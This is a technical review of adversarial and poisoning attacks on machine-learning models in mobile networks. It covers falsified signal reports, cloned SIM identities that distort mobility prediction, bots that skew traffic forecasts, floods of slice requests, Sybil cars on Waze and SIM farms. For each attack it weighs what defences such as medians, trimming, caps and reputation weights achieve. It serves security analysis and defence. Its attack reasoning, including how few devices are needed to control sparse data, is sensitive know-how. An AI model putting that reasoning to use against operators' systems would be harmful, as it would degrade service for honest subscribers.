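As a defence, retraining the encoder and decoder on contaminated measurements reduced the error by 2.40 to 3.79 dB across six conditions, measured after the attacker adapted to the new version. The largest of these reductions, applied to the test above, would still leave an error of about half the channel's energy.

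This training could help an uncompromised phone near an attacker's transmitter, but it gives less protection against a compromised phone. The encoder runs on the device, so altered firmware could skip it and send any bits. If the firmware sent the correct encoding of a channel that doesn't exist, the decoder would reconstruct that channel accurately.

### Beam reports

At very high frequencies, a base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams and has to find the one that reaches the user. Trying every beam takes time, so a neural network can predict the best one from the signal strengths measured on a few. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses even fewer measurements, keeping only those that help determine the best beam. The paper treats the resulting neural network as vulnerable to small changes in signal strength that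 make it choose the wrong beam. An attacker without access to the neural network could use a transfer attack.

A shorter list of signal strengths saves radio time, but each remaining value probably has more influence on the choice of beam, and there are fewer others to compare it with. The attacker in the paper may be a jammer. Where the device reports the signal strengths itself, altered firmware could change them in the same way without transmitting any interference, though a wrong beam would mostly harm that device's own connection.

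Beam decisions that cover whole areas could affect more people. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for ranking risks to machine-learning systems, considers beam hopping, in which a transmitter moves its beams between areas according to demand. It gives 6.41 to a scenario in which compromised devices poison the retraining data and 6.35 to one in which they mislead the finished model with a transfer attack. These scores are structured judgements about hypothetical attacks, so such a small difference should carry little weight.

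### Models that assign cells and spectrum

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results instead of showing it correct answers. It suits decisions such as which cell should serve each user, where nobody knows the best answer in advance. This also means the network has no list of correct decisions that could be used to detect bad ones.

Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, attacked a model that assigns devices to cells. It estimates the capacity of each link from RSRP and takes into account that users of a cell share its capacity:

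rate = log₂(1 + P / N₀) / n

Here P is the RSRP, N₀ is the noise power and n is the number of users in the cell. A cell with a link capacity of 6 bits per second per hertz gives each user 1.2 if it serves 5 users, but only 0.4 if it serves 15. The attacker therefore chose false RSRP values that would make the model crowd users into the same large cell.

The simulated network had 6 cells and 50 devices. The researchers measured the coverage rate, the data rate that all but the slowest 5% of users exceed. Without an attack, the model's coverage rate was 54% higher than that from simply connecting each device to its strongest cell. An attacker who could change RSRP values by up to 20 dB, a factor of 100, cut the coverage rate by 15% when falsifying the values of 10 devices and by 22% when falsifying those of 20.

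Three details make these losses hard to interpret:

- With 50 users, the slowest 5% are two or three people. The results don't separate honest users from those whose measurements the attacker changed, so some of the loss may fall on the attacker's own devices.
- The researchers simulated a jammer that disturbs measurements from outside and knows the whole model. The model would respond in the same way to the same values from altered firmware, but someone with ten phones would not know the other 40 devices' measurements or the model's parameters.
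- They tested random errors on the strongest-cell rule but report no such test on the learned model. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss comes from clever choices and how much from bad data of any kind.

An attacker who used a substitute model with random, untrained parameters cut the coverage rate by about 10% when changing all devices' measurements by up to 9 dB. An attacker with full knowledge cut it by about 13%, so detailed knowledge added little at that size of error.

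The learned model still outperformed the strongest-cell rule when 20 of the 50 devices reported false values. The rule gave a coverage rate of 0.20 gigabits per second. The model improved on that by 54% without the attack and lost 22% under it, which leaves about 0.24 gigabits per second. On these figures, an operator that returned to the simple rule for safety would have had worse coverage than one that kept the model.

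The attack barely changed the network's total capacity, so an operator who monitored only capacity would miss it. The better of two defences penalises the model during training if a limited change in RSRP would alter its preferred choice. This improved the coverage rate by about 15% over the undefended model and kept working for errors of up to 21 dB, at which point ordinary adversarial training no longer helped.

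*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger losses for a model that assigns blocks of spectrum. The data came from a network emulator with 4 base stations and 40 devices, and the attacker knew the model and repeatedly adjusted its inputs.

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of attempts to assign spectrum | 82.58% | 22.26% |
| Number of successful assignments | 52,511 | 9,473 |
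| Data rate for mobile broadband | 3.39 Mbps | 2.36 Mbps |
| Data rate for services that need very low delay | 0.05 Mbps | 0.03 Mbps |

The paper calls the first row a packet delivery rate and says it declined by 77.74%. That number is 100 minus 22.26, which would be the decline if the original rate had been 100%. The rate actually fell by about 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original value. The reported 40% loss for low-delay services is also uncertain, because the two rates are so small that, given rounding, the true loss could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%.

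Ergu and colleagues suggest that compromised devices or jammers could carry out the attack by spoofing noise and signal power. But the model's inputs also include transmission rates, transmit power and existing assignments, which the base station sets or counts itself. An attacker who controls phones could change the reported channel quality directly, but could affect the other inputs only through the effects of that change. The results show how badly the model can fail when someone manipulates all its inputs, and phones alone might do much less damage.

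In *FGGM*, a group of malicious users sends false channel information to a learned scheduler to reduce throughput, without knowing the other users' exact channels. The scheduler rescales its inputs using their mean and variance, and the attackers use these statistics to estimate the range of the other users' values. The attackers still need information from inside the model that a phone does not normally receive.

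### Reports that expose false base stations

Operators also use measurement reports to detect false base stations. These imitate real ones, often with an unusually strong signal, to attract phones and identify or track their owners. Nearby phones may list a false station among their neighbouring cells when they report to the real network. According to 3GPP's *Examples of using measurement reports*, part of the 5G security specification, the reported signal strengths, locations, frequencies and cell identities can all help reveal it.

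Ericsson's *Detecting false base stations in mobile networks* describes laboratory tests of the simplest check, which compares reported cells with the operator's database. To imitate a false station, the engineers deleted a real test cell from the database, and the system flagged the cell when a phone reported it. The system also flagged a cell with a foreign country code, and a 2G cell after the engineers removed all 2G cells from the database. Ericsson says checks like these carry almost no risk of false alarms. That holds if the phones report correctly, but altered firmware could report a cell that doesn't exist.

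A false report of an unknown cell would waste the operator's time, since the operator may try to locate the transmitter. It would not cast suspicion on a genuine station, because that station's identity is in the database. To do that, an attacker would have to target a check based on how a station's signal behaves.

*RBS-MLP*, one such detector, uses a neural network to detect signals that rise and fall unusually quickly as a vehicle passes, because false stations often transmit at high power for short periods. It monitors each new station for a probation period and removes suspect stations from the list before the mobile network chooses a cell for the vehicle. In simulations of vehicles on a motorway with 30 genuine stations and six false ones, it was up to 99.9% accurate.

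The simulated vehicles accurately reported the signals they received. An altered device could instead report a sudden rise and fall in a genuine station's signal, and the detector might then exclude that station from handovers. The attacker would gain little if the exclusion applied only to the device that sent the report, but honest drivers could lose their best cell if the detector flagged the station across the network. This is an inference from the design, and the detector's accuracy figures do not test it.

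Hiding a false station is harder than inventing one. The attacker's devices can omit it from their reports, but the database check fails if even one unaltered phone lists the unknown cell. The attacker would benefit only if the network discounted that phone's report. 3GPP suggests comparing reports from several devices to filter out incorrect ones from a rogue device, which would stop a single device from inventing stations. But if the network simply followed the majority, several altered devices could cause it to reject the correct report. A false station with a short range may be visible to only one or two subscribers, whose correct reports would then look like errors to be filtered out.

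## False movement and traffic patterns

The network measures where a device goes, when it connects and how much data it sends, so an attacker can't forge these inputs. But an attacker can make devices behave in ways that ordinary subscribers would not, and a model will treat the result as normal demand or movement.

### One subscriber who appears in two places

Al Atiiq and colleagues attacked models that predict which cell a subscriber will connect to and for how long. They simulated 10,000 subscribers for each of three kinds of movement: office workers who commute, taxi drivers who travel to random destinations, and street vendors who wander a small area. They trained separate models for each group on four days of movement and tested them on the fifth. Without an attack, accuracy was 75.2% for commuters, 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for vendors.

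The attacker wants to create strange movements without carrying phones around, and does so by giving several devices the same subscriber identity. In the simplest version, the devices work in pairs:

1. One device connects to a nearby cell while its clone, somewhere else, stays silent.
2. At the next time step, the first device disconnects and the clone connects to a cell near it.
3. The two keep taking turns.

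The network sees one subscriber jumping back and forth, although neither device has moved.

Cloning the SIM cards is the hardest part of the attack. The study cites earlier work that extracted the secret keys of 3G and 4G SIM cards by measuring the cards' power use. An attacker who had bought the cards would have plenty of time to do this. The study simulated the clones rather than copying real cards.

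With 100 attacking devices, accuracy for commuters fell from 75% to 40%. Groups of five or ten clones did less damage than pairs. The researchers also simulated an attacker who carries many phones along one route, as in the Google Maps demonstration. This had little effect, though it made the taxi model slightly more accurate because the carried phones were easier to predict than the taxis.

### Why accuracy fell to 40%

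Average accuracy fell because the attacking devices added many events that the model could not predict. Accuracy on honest subscribers' events did not change noticeably, because the history the model uses for each subscriber contains only that subscriber's movements.

An event is one connection to a cell. According to the paper, the 10,000 commuters produced 110,811 events, while 200 attacking devices working in pairs produced 142,560. The second number equals 99 × 1,440, so each cloned identity apparently produced about one event a minute for a day. Half as many attackers would produce about 71,280 events:

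| | Honest commuters | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 10,000 | 100 |
| Subscriber identities | 10,000 | 50 |
| Events | 110,811 | About 71,280 |
| Events per identity | 11 | About 1,426 |
| Share of devices | 99% | 1% |
| Share of events | 61% | 39% |

If the model predicted every attacking event wrongly, its average accuracy would be

0.752 × 110,811 / (110,811 + 71,280) ≈ 0.46

This is a reconstruction, because the paper does not give the number of events for 100 attacking devices. It accounts for most of the drop but not the last six percentage points, even though it assumes that the model gets every attacking event wrong. An accuracy of 40% would require about 97,500 attacking events. The paper does not explain the remaining gap.

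Pairs worked best because they produced the most events in total. Each identity produced about 1,400 events whether two, five or ten devices shared it, and 200 devices make 100 identities in pairs but only 20 in groups of ten.

The attack should affect the vendors much less, since they change cells more often and produced 613,306 events. The same 71,280 attacking events would be about 10% of that group's total and would reduce accuracy from 37.6% to about 34%. The attacker's share of the events therefore depends on both the number of honest subscribers and how active they are.

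If the lower average led the operator to retrain the model on recent data, predictions for honest subscribers could become less accurate. Al Atiiq and colleagues expect this but left the test to future work. The harm might be small, because the model's inputs include the subscriber's identity and most-used cell, so a retrained model could learn the clones' behaviour separately from everyone else's. But with two-fifths of the training events coming from clones, fitting them might also make the model less accurate for commuters.

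### Clustering, speed checks and caps

The researchers tried to separate attackers from honest subscribers with k-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, in this case two, so that each point is close to the centre of its group. The clones were easy to separate because they stayed connected for the same length of time before every jump, while honest subscribers' stays varied. An operator could leave the suspicious group out of the next round of training.

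The paper illustrates the result with one street vendor and one attacking identity, and does not report how often the method mistakes honest subscribers for attackers. K-means always returns a preset number of groups, so on a day without an attack it would still split honest subscribers in two, and the operator would need another way to tell that neither group was malicious.

An attacker could vary the length of each stay to avoid detection, but longer stays produce fewer events. Fifty cloned identities staying for ten minutes on average would produce about 7,200 events a day. By the same calculation as before, accuracy would fall only to about 71%. Al Atiiq and colleagues recognise this trade-off but leave it open.

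A speed check looks for movements that are physically impossible. Because a phone can be anywhere in a cell's coverage area, the check should use the shortest distance it could have travelled:

v = (D − r₁ − r₂) / t

Here D is the distance between the two base stations, r₁ and r₂ are the distances their signals reach, and t is the time between connections. Suppose each signal reaches 1 kilometre and the subscriber changes cells within a minute. If the base stations are 10 kilometres apart, the subscriber must have travelled at 480 kilometres per hour or more, which is impossible in city traffic. If they are 3 kilometres apart, 60 kilometres per hour would be enough, and the jump would pass the check.

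The study did not test a speed check. Its attackers chose cells at random, so some jumps would have failed the check, but others were between neighbouring cells and could have passed. An attacker who knew about the check could use only nearby cells. Where two cells overlap, a single device might switch between them every minute without needing a clone. Uncompromised phones sometimes switch back and forth in such places, so a stricter speed limit would not solve the problem.

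A cap on each subscriber's influence doesn't require the operator to decide who is an attacker. Robust averaging has the same advantage, since it limits the effect of extreme values. One version of the cap gives every event a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of events from that subscriber, so each identity has a total weight of 1. The 50 clones would then reduce average accuracy from 75.2% to about 74.8%. To regain a 39% share, the attacker would need about 6,400 identities.

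A drawback of equal weights is that they do not account for network load. A vendor who changes cells 60 times causes more work for the network than a commuter who changes 11 times, and accurate predictions for the vendor may be more valuable. With a looser cap of 60 events per identity, the clones could contribute 3,000 events, lowering accuracy to about 73%. This cap would affect few commuters but would discard some data from the vendors, who averaged 61 events each.

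The cap seems the best of the three remedies against this attack because it limits the damage even if the clones move plausibly and vary their timing. Its protection depends on the attacker having few identities. A speed check would still help remove impossible records before training.

### Six devices that pad their traffic

Apruzzese and colleagues tested retraining on their model that uses summaries of network connections to assign high-priority slices. The model separates active use, such as web browsing, from background activity, such as a phone checking for updates.

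The researchers used real traffic recorded on a university campus in 2013 as a substitute for 5G data. They trained a separate random forest on each of eight recordings. Average accuracy was 99%, but more than 95% of the connections were background activity, so a model that labeled everything as background would also have scored above 95%. A better measure is the F1 score for active connections, which was 0.81. It combines the share of active connections the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

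The attacker controlled six devices and added up to 300 random bytes to the packets they sent. The researchers altered the original packets and then rebuilt the connection summaries, so the summaries reflected the padding's effects on other features.

The trained models performed only slightly worse on the altered traffic for three of the devices, but much worse for the other three. The myopic attacker would not know which devices were working. The direct errors affected only the attacker's own connections, although a wrong slice assignment could also leave other users with fewer resources.

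For the retraining attack, the researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the six devices' training records with altered versions, retrained the models and tested them on unaltered traffic from the whole network. The altered records made up between 1% and 5% of all the training data. Performance began to fall once at least half of the six devices' records were altered, which was probably about 3% of all the training data.

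Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's output probabilities, did not stop either attack, though it slightly improved accuracy on clean data.

The experiment shows that a few devices can damage a model through its training data even when the operator labels every connection correctly. Their share of the network is unclear. The researchers say the six devices were about 5% of the hosts, but they also say the campus had almost 300 internal hosts, which would make six about 2%. The test data also included the six devices' own normal traffic. Because active connections were rare, these devices may have supplied many of the examples from which the model learned to recognise such connections. If so, six randomly chosen phones would probably do less damage.

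### Bots that distort traffic forecasts

Operators forecast traffic to decide how much capacity each area needs and which base stations can save power. Bots can distort these forecasts by downloading or sending data in selected cells. *DEEXP* (Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses malware on phones or connected sensors to do this. The malware can read which cell a device is using and needs no special privileges to send data.

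One study used traffic records from Milan and another large European city, dividing each city into squares 325 metres wide. It trained neural networks to forecast traffic or required capacity ten minutes ahead. Each network used the last three measurements from a block of 25 squares to forecast the middle one. Extra traffic in one square could therefore distort the forecast for another up to two squares away, even if demand there had not changed.

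The researchers used explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, to find the most influential square, and then added traffic there. Adding up to 10% of the average traffic as much as doubled the forecast error among the worst-affected tenth of the neural networks. Adding about 20% raised it to as much as three and a half times its original size.

Some of these errors were overestimates, which made the operator reserve too much capacity and waste money. Others were underestimates, which can leave users with poor service. An attacker can therefore add traffic in one place and cause a shortage in another.

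These results depend on the extra traffic reaching the right square at the right time. The explanation methods need access to the trained neural network, which the attacker in the scenario does not have. An attacker could not simply choose a crowded area, because the correlation between the rankings of squares by traffic and by influence was close to zero. The most influential square also changed over time. The experiment allowed a new target square for every forecast, but a real botnet would need devices in many squares to do the same. The paper does not give the number of bots the attack would need.

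The error is also harder to interpret when the bots are in the square whose traffic the model predicts. If they keep downloading, demand there really is higher, and a higher forecast may be right. It is wrong only if the bots stop or move elsewhere before the network uses it.

As a defence, Moghadas Gholian and colleagues watched for a sudden drop in accuracy and then replaced the suspicious base station's traffic with data from the same hour a week earlier. In their example, this brought the forecast close to its original level. But they note that concerts, sports events and disasters can also cause sudden changes in traffic. Replacing the data during a concert would hide the crowd from the model when people there needed more capacity. The method would also fail if the attack had already been running a week earlier.

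An operator who monitors only the average forecast error could miss such an attack. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about road traffic, where a large error at a few locations barely changes the network-wide average. Suppose a mobile operator forecasts traffic for 1,000 cells with an average error of 10 units. If the error in one cell rises from 10 to 35, the average rises only to 10.025. The average was also misleading in the mobility study, but there it fell sharply while honest users' predictions stayed the same. Operators therefore need to measure errors separately for individual cells and groups of subscribers.

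Earlier studies assume an attacker who can do things that bots cannot. In *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), the attacker can change the data of many base stations at will. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), the attacker adds fake base stations to a system in which base stations train a shared model.

### Floods of slice requests

Devices can also request network resources they don't need. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes botnets that repeatedly connect and disconnect. Each request takes little work for the device to send but much more for the network to process. Devices that can use several slices could also move to whichever one is easiest to disrupt. Slices often share radio equipment, so overloading one can slow down another that the attacker's devices have not joined. *Quantum-Augmented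 AI/ML for O-RAN* adds that a flood of connection requests can overwhelm the anomaly detectors meant to detect it.

An attacker may not need to send requests unusually often. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulated a base station with 11 blocks of spectrum and three honest devices. Each request had a priority from 1 to 5, and a reinforcement-learning model chose which requests to serve so as to maximise their total priority over time. One attacking device sent requests at the same rate as each honest device, but always with priority 5. It watched which blocks were free and learned how many to request.

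| Attack | Total priority served | Honest users' part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,783 | 1,783 |
| Requests of random size | 1,905 | 1,630 |
| Smallest possible requests | 2,769 | 614 |
| Learned request sizes | 2,593 | 523 |

Honest devices made up three-quarters of the devices but lost 71% of their served priority. Total served priority rose by 45%, so an operator who looked only at the model's own measure of success would have thought that service had improved. The attacker's learning algorithm added little, because always asking for a single block did almost as much damage.

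Adding honest users reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 50 honest devices, a single attacking device cut their served priority by 46%, from 3,859 to 2,100. The attacker sent no more requests than anyone else, unlike the clones in the mobility attack, which gained influence by producing far more events than other subscribers. A cap on requests would therefore not have helped.

The high priority of the attacker's requests explains part of the effect. When the attacker chose priorities at random, honest devices kept 65% of their original total instead of 29%. But replacing the learned model with a simple first-come, first-served rule, which ignores priority, would not have protected them. Under that rule, honest devices received only 30% as much during the attack as without it, because the attacker could still see free blocks and fit its requests to them.

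The simulation probably overstates the danger in one respect, because a device in a commercial 5G network can't usually give itself the highest priority. The operator decides which slices a subscription can use and what priority its traffic gets. The result is most relevant to networks that let devices or apps declare how urgent their requests are.

Limiting the resources each device can hold would address the problem more directly than limiting how often it can request them. *Secure Edge Server for Network Slicing and Resource Allocation in Open RAN* (2025) demonstrates a system that can impose such limits. A server for each slice monitors traffic and gives every device an anomaly score. An xApp uses the score to adjust the device's share of spectrum and disconnects the device if the score reaches 100%. This should work well against an obvious flood of requests, but a malicious device that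 sends requests at a normal rate might get a low score. A fixed limit on spectrum would constrain that device too, though it could slow down honest users who briefly need more.

Attackers can disrupt slicing without controlling any subscriber's device, and those attacks need other defences. In *Integrity Under Siege* (2025), a rogue base station alters slice requests from uncompromised phones, moving the phones from a broadband slice to one for simple sensors and cutting their bandwidth by 95%. A limit on each phone would not help, because the original requests were normal. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies a jammer that causes transmissions to fail, which gives a learning model misleading feedback about its decisions. The model gradually recovers after the jamming stops because it keeps learning from new results.

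## How many devices an attack needs

Ten altered modems would be 0.001% of the subscribers in a city with a million of them. If all ten report from one street where 20 other devices are active, they are a third of the devices there, and that is the proportion that matters to a coverage map of the street. What an attacker needs is a large share of the data behind one decision:

s = mk / (mk + nh)

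If m attacking devices send k readings each and n honest devices send h each, the attacking devices supply mk/(mk + nh) of all readings. If the ten modems report five times as often as the other devices, their share of the readings rises from 33% to 71%. The mobility experiments showed the same effect, as 1% of the devices produced roughly 39% of the events.

The amount of data behind a decision varies widely. A model that predicts one device's next CQI may use only that device's reports. In the power allocation experiments, one device supplied one position in 20. A traffic forecast for a whole city might use millions of records. An attacker with few devices would therefore do best when few other devices are supplying data, such as in a village, on a new road or late at night.

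### One square of a coverage map

*A Tutorial on Learning-Based Radio Map Construction* (2026) warns that altering a small part of the signal reports can hide a coverage hole or create a false hotspot. It also asks researchers to state what fraction of the reports an attacker controls and by how many decibels they are changed. Both numbers matter even in the simplest maps, which divide the area into squares and show one typical RSRP for each.

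A rule that turns many readings into one number is called an estimator, and its breakdown point describes how much false data it can withstand. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives the definition that Donoho and Huber published in 1983. Start with n good readings, add m arbitrary ones, and find the smallest share

m / (n + m)

at which the added readings can push the result as far as the attacker likes.

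For the mean, a single false reading is enough. If every false reading differs from the honest average by L, the mean moves by

L × m / (n + m)

and L has no limit in the definition. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays between the lowest and highest honest readings until m reaches n. Its breakdown point is therefore one half. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), no estimator can do better if it follows the data in the ordinary way, rising by 5 dB when every reading rises by 5 dB. An estimator that ignores the data can do better, since nobody can manipulate a map that displays −90 dBm everywhere, but such a map is useless.

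Suppose a busy square has 200 honest readings and an attacker adds ten that are 40 dB too low. The mean falls by 1.9 dB. If the honest readings have a standard deviation of 8 dB, which is fairly typical of a city, the median falls by only about 0.5 dB.

Now take a square with four honest devices, which report −78, −82, −85 and −91 dBm. The attacker's devices all report −124 dBm, again 40 dB below the honest average.

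| False readings | Share of the data | Mean (dBm) | Median (dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −84 | −83.5 |
| 1 | 20% | −92 | −85 |
| 2 | 33% | −97.3 | −88 |
| 3 | 43% | −101.1 | −91 |
| 4 | 50% | −104 | −107.5 |
| 5 | 56% | −106.2 | −124 |

The median is clearly better than the mean with up to three false readings, but worse with four. With five, the map shows whatever value the attacker chooses. In squares with few readings, the median tolerates slightly less than the theoretical limit of half false readings. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the limit as 40% for ten readings and a third for three.

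An attacker rarely needs to move the result without limit, and couldn't anyway, because 5G measurement reports only have room for RSRP values from −156 to −31 dBm. A more practical question is how many devices it takes to cause a particular error. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a measure for this, the smallest share of false data that produces a chosen deviation. For the mean, an error of d requires

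m ≥ nd / (L − d)

Causing a 6 dB error in the busy square takes 36 devices, or 15% of the data. Moving the median that far takes about 110 devices, or 35%. The median is much harder to move, but the attacker still needs well under half of the data.

These figures assume that the map averages decibels. If it averages power in milliwatts instead, an attacker could easily hide a coverage hole but could hardly fake one. A single reading that is 40 dB too high counts as much as 10,000 ordinary ones, so in a square with 200 similar honest readings it would raise the average by about 17 dB. Ten readings that are 40 dB too low would reduce the average in that square by only 0.2 dB.

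The calculations also assume that the operator caps each device at one reading per square. Keeping older readings would reduce the effect of a short attack, but the map would take longer to show a new building or a failed antenna. Neither measure protects a rule that uses a fixed count, such as the ten-neighbour rule for outages.

### What trimming and reputation cost honest users

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. In the busy square, trimming 10% at each end removes the 21 lowest of the 210 readings, including all ten false ones. In the sparse square, trimming 20% at each end removes a single false reading and gives −86 dBm. If there are two false readings, one remains after trimming and lowers the result to −95.5 dBm.

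Trimming can also discard honest readings that happen to be extreme. If 12 of 200 readings come from an underground car park with almost no signal, a 10% trim discards all 12, and the operator never learns that drivers there can't make an emergency call. The median wouldn't reveal the problem either, and the plain mean would barely show it.

An operator looking for coverage holes might therefore map the fifth percentile, the level that 95% of readings exceed. This would reveal the car park, but 11 false readings added to 200 honest ones are enough to control that percentile. Finding coverage holes depends on unusual readings, which robust averaging does not protect.

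The same difficulty arises in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Many defences exclude participants whose contributions lie far from the rest. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) criticises these defences for assuming that honest participants have similar data.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) tested robust rules for combining contributions when honest participants have different data. Ten honest participants each had examples of a different handwritten digit, while between one and nine malicious participants reversed the direction of their contributions. The rules failed before a quarter of the participants were malicious, although earlier theory suggested they would hold until half were.

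One common remedy, bucketing, averages contributions in small groups before applying the robust rule. This makes the rule's inputs more alike, but one bad contribution can spoil its whole group's average. With groups of two, the breakdown point can fall from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026). These results concern model training, so the exact percentages don't apply to a signal map, but the underlying problem probably does, since signal strength in a basement flat and a rooftop office can differ by tens of decibels.

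Instead of discarding readings, the network can give each device a reputation weight based on its past behaviour, such as how often its reports agreed with its neighbours'. It can then use the weighted median, which is the reading at which the weights, added up from the lowest reading to the highest, reach half the total. The weighted median remains bounded as long as corrupted readings hold less than half the total weight, according to *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026).

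Weighting reports by reputation helps if the attacker's devices are new, but an attacker can let a modem report correctly for a year before using it to send false reports. Suppose four hikers pass through a map square with phones that the network has rarely seen there, each with a weight of 0.2. The attacker's modem, with a weight of 1, then holds 56% of the total weight and sets the median alone. With equal weights, the attacker would have needed five devices. The method also lowers the weight of someone whose thick stone walls make their reports differ from the neighbours' every day, which makes the map less accurate for their house.

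### Simulated cars on Waze

All these estimates assume that each apparent device is real. An attacker may instead create Sybil identities, which are many apparent devices that one party controls. The best-known Sybil experiments on a live service that learns from phones targeted Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' positions and speeds.

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that a Sybil attack on a social navigation service takes few resources. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how many false cars it takes to make Waze show a traffic jam. They ran their tests at night on empty roads and stopped if a real user came near. One slow virtual car was always enough when no real Waze users were around, on roads in six US states and Canada.

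Real traffic makes the attack harder. By mixing slow and fast virtual cars, the researchers inferred how Waze combined their speeds:

S = (S₁N₁ + S̄N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Here N₁ is the number of cars in the larger group, S₁ is that group's speed, N₂ is the number in the smaller group and S̄ is the plain average speed of all the cars. Suppose three real cars drive at 65 miles per hour and two false ones at 10. The plain average is 43, but the formula gives 56 because it gives more weight to the majority. With four false cars, the false cars are the majority, so the extra weight goes to them and the result falls to 20, well below the 40 at which Waze showed congestion on a highway.

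One script could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day. One server ran 1,000 virtual cars using about 2% of its processing power, whereas the Berlin handcart needed 99 actual phones. When the researchers sent all 1,000 cars slowly along a rural Texas highway, Waze showed a jam after five minutes, and it lasted for the whole hour of the test.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues proposed using physical encounters between phones:

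1. When two cars seem to be close together, the server tells one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi name.
2. The other phone proves that it is nearby by sending that name back to the server.
3. The server records the encounter as a link between the two phones.
4. Trust spreads along these links from a few known places, such as public Wi-Fi networks, and phones that receive little of it look suspicious.

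Simulated cars can't come near real ones, so they can link to honest users only through physical phones that the attacker drives around. In highway tests, the Wi-Fi check worked 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The method for detecting false cars was tested only in simulation, with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 Sybil identities. When the attacker used one physical phone, the method ranked a random Sybil below a random honest user more than 98% of the time, even after 50,000 encounters. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to make the ranking no better than chance. Smaller groups of Sybils were somewhat harder to detect, with a success rate of 90% for a group of 20.

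Little of this applies directly to subscribers with SIM cards. A script can open a Waze account, but each identity on a mobile network needs a paid-for SIM and a radio within range of a cell. However, a map square with no readings from honest users is just as easy to control as an empty road in Waze.

The encounter defence has not been tested on SIM subscribers, and it would suit them less well. Many connected sensors have no Wi-Fi, and those that stay in one place encounter few other devices. Honest people in remote areas might also have too few encounters to earn much trust. The main weakness is that the defence targets virtual devices. An attacker can distort one sparse map square with five real modems, all of which could pass the Wi-Fi check.

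### Botnets and SIM farms

Some botnets contain millions of devices, but most of those devices are not mobile subscribers. BadBox 2.0 often came preinstalled on cheap streaming boxes, tablets and projectors (Android Authority, 2025). TV boxes also make up much of the Kimwolf botnet (Krebs on Security, 2026). NetNut, also known as Popa, rented out the internet connections of smart TVs and streaming boxes (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks*, 2026). XCPE did much the same until its takedown in November (Krebs on Security, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, 2026).

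Compromised phones appear in smaller numbers. Help Net Security's *Low-cost Android phones are arriving with malware that owners can’t uninstall* (2026) reports on Midnight Mimosa, malware that the security company Bitdefender found in the firmware of budget phones.

SIM farms are the main exception to the pattern, because they exist to use mobile networks. Their machines hold hundreds or thousands of SIM cards, mostly for scam calls, phishing texts and fake accounts. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) dismantled a SIM-farm network around New York, HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* describes a recent series of US raids, and Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026) covers the seizure of a farm in Riga.

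| Network | Reported | Size | On a mobile network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | July 2025 | 10 million devices | Mostly not |
| Kimwolf | January 2026 | About 2 million devices | Mostly not |
| NetNut | July 2026 | At least 2 million devices | Mostly not |
| XCPE | November 2026 | Over 1.3 million devices | Mostly not |
| Midnight Mimosa | October 2026 | Thousands of phones | Yes, when not on Wi-Fi |
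| New York SIM farm | September 2025 | 100,000 SIM cards | Yes |
| US seizures since 2024 | July 2026 | Over 500,000 SIM cards | Yes |
| Riga SIM farm | November 2026 | About 4,450 active SIM cards | Yes |

The last column is inferred from the types of device because the reports don't give the number of mobile connections. The botnet figures can't be added up because they overlap. Google Threat Intelligence Group found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0. None of the figures is a separate count of routers. Most home routers use cable or fibre, and a router that uses 5G is a single subscriber however many infected TV boxes connect through it.

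Infected phones don't necessarily send their traffic over the mobile network. SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026) describes a network that included smartphones but routed its customers' traffic through home internet connections. Such traffic would not appear in the data used to model mobile demand.

Botnets are also spread thinly. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) cites counts of roughly 26,000 to 42,000 XCPE devices in each of Germany, the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. If 42,000 infected devices in Germany were all phones, there would be one for every 2,000 residents, and a cell serving 200 people would contain 0.1 infected phones on average. If the phones were scattered at random, the chance of finding four in a particular cell would be about 4 in a million, and only one or two cells in the whole country would have that many.

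A SIM farm instead concentrates its identities in one place. If all the cards in the US seizures came from the 68 farms that investigators disrupted, the average farm had about 7,400. That is more than the 6,400 identities that would defeat equal weighting in the mobility example, although cards in one building can't easily imitate commuters crossing a city. The cards may not all be connected at once, since a farm can have more cards than modems. But even a tenth of the Riga cards, if active in one cell, would have outnumbered the ordinary users of many cells.

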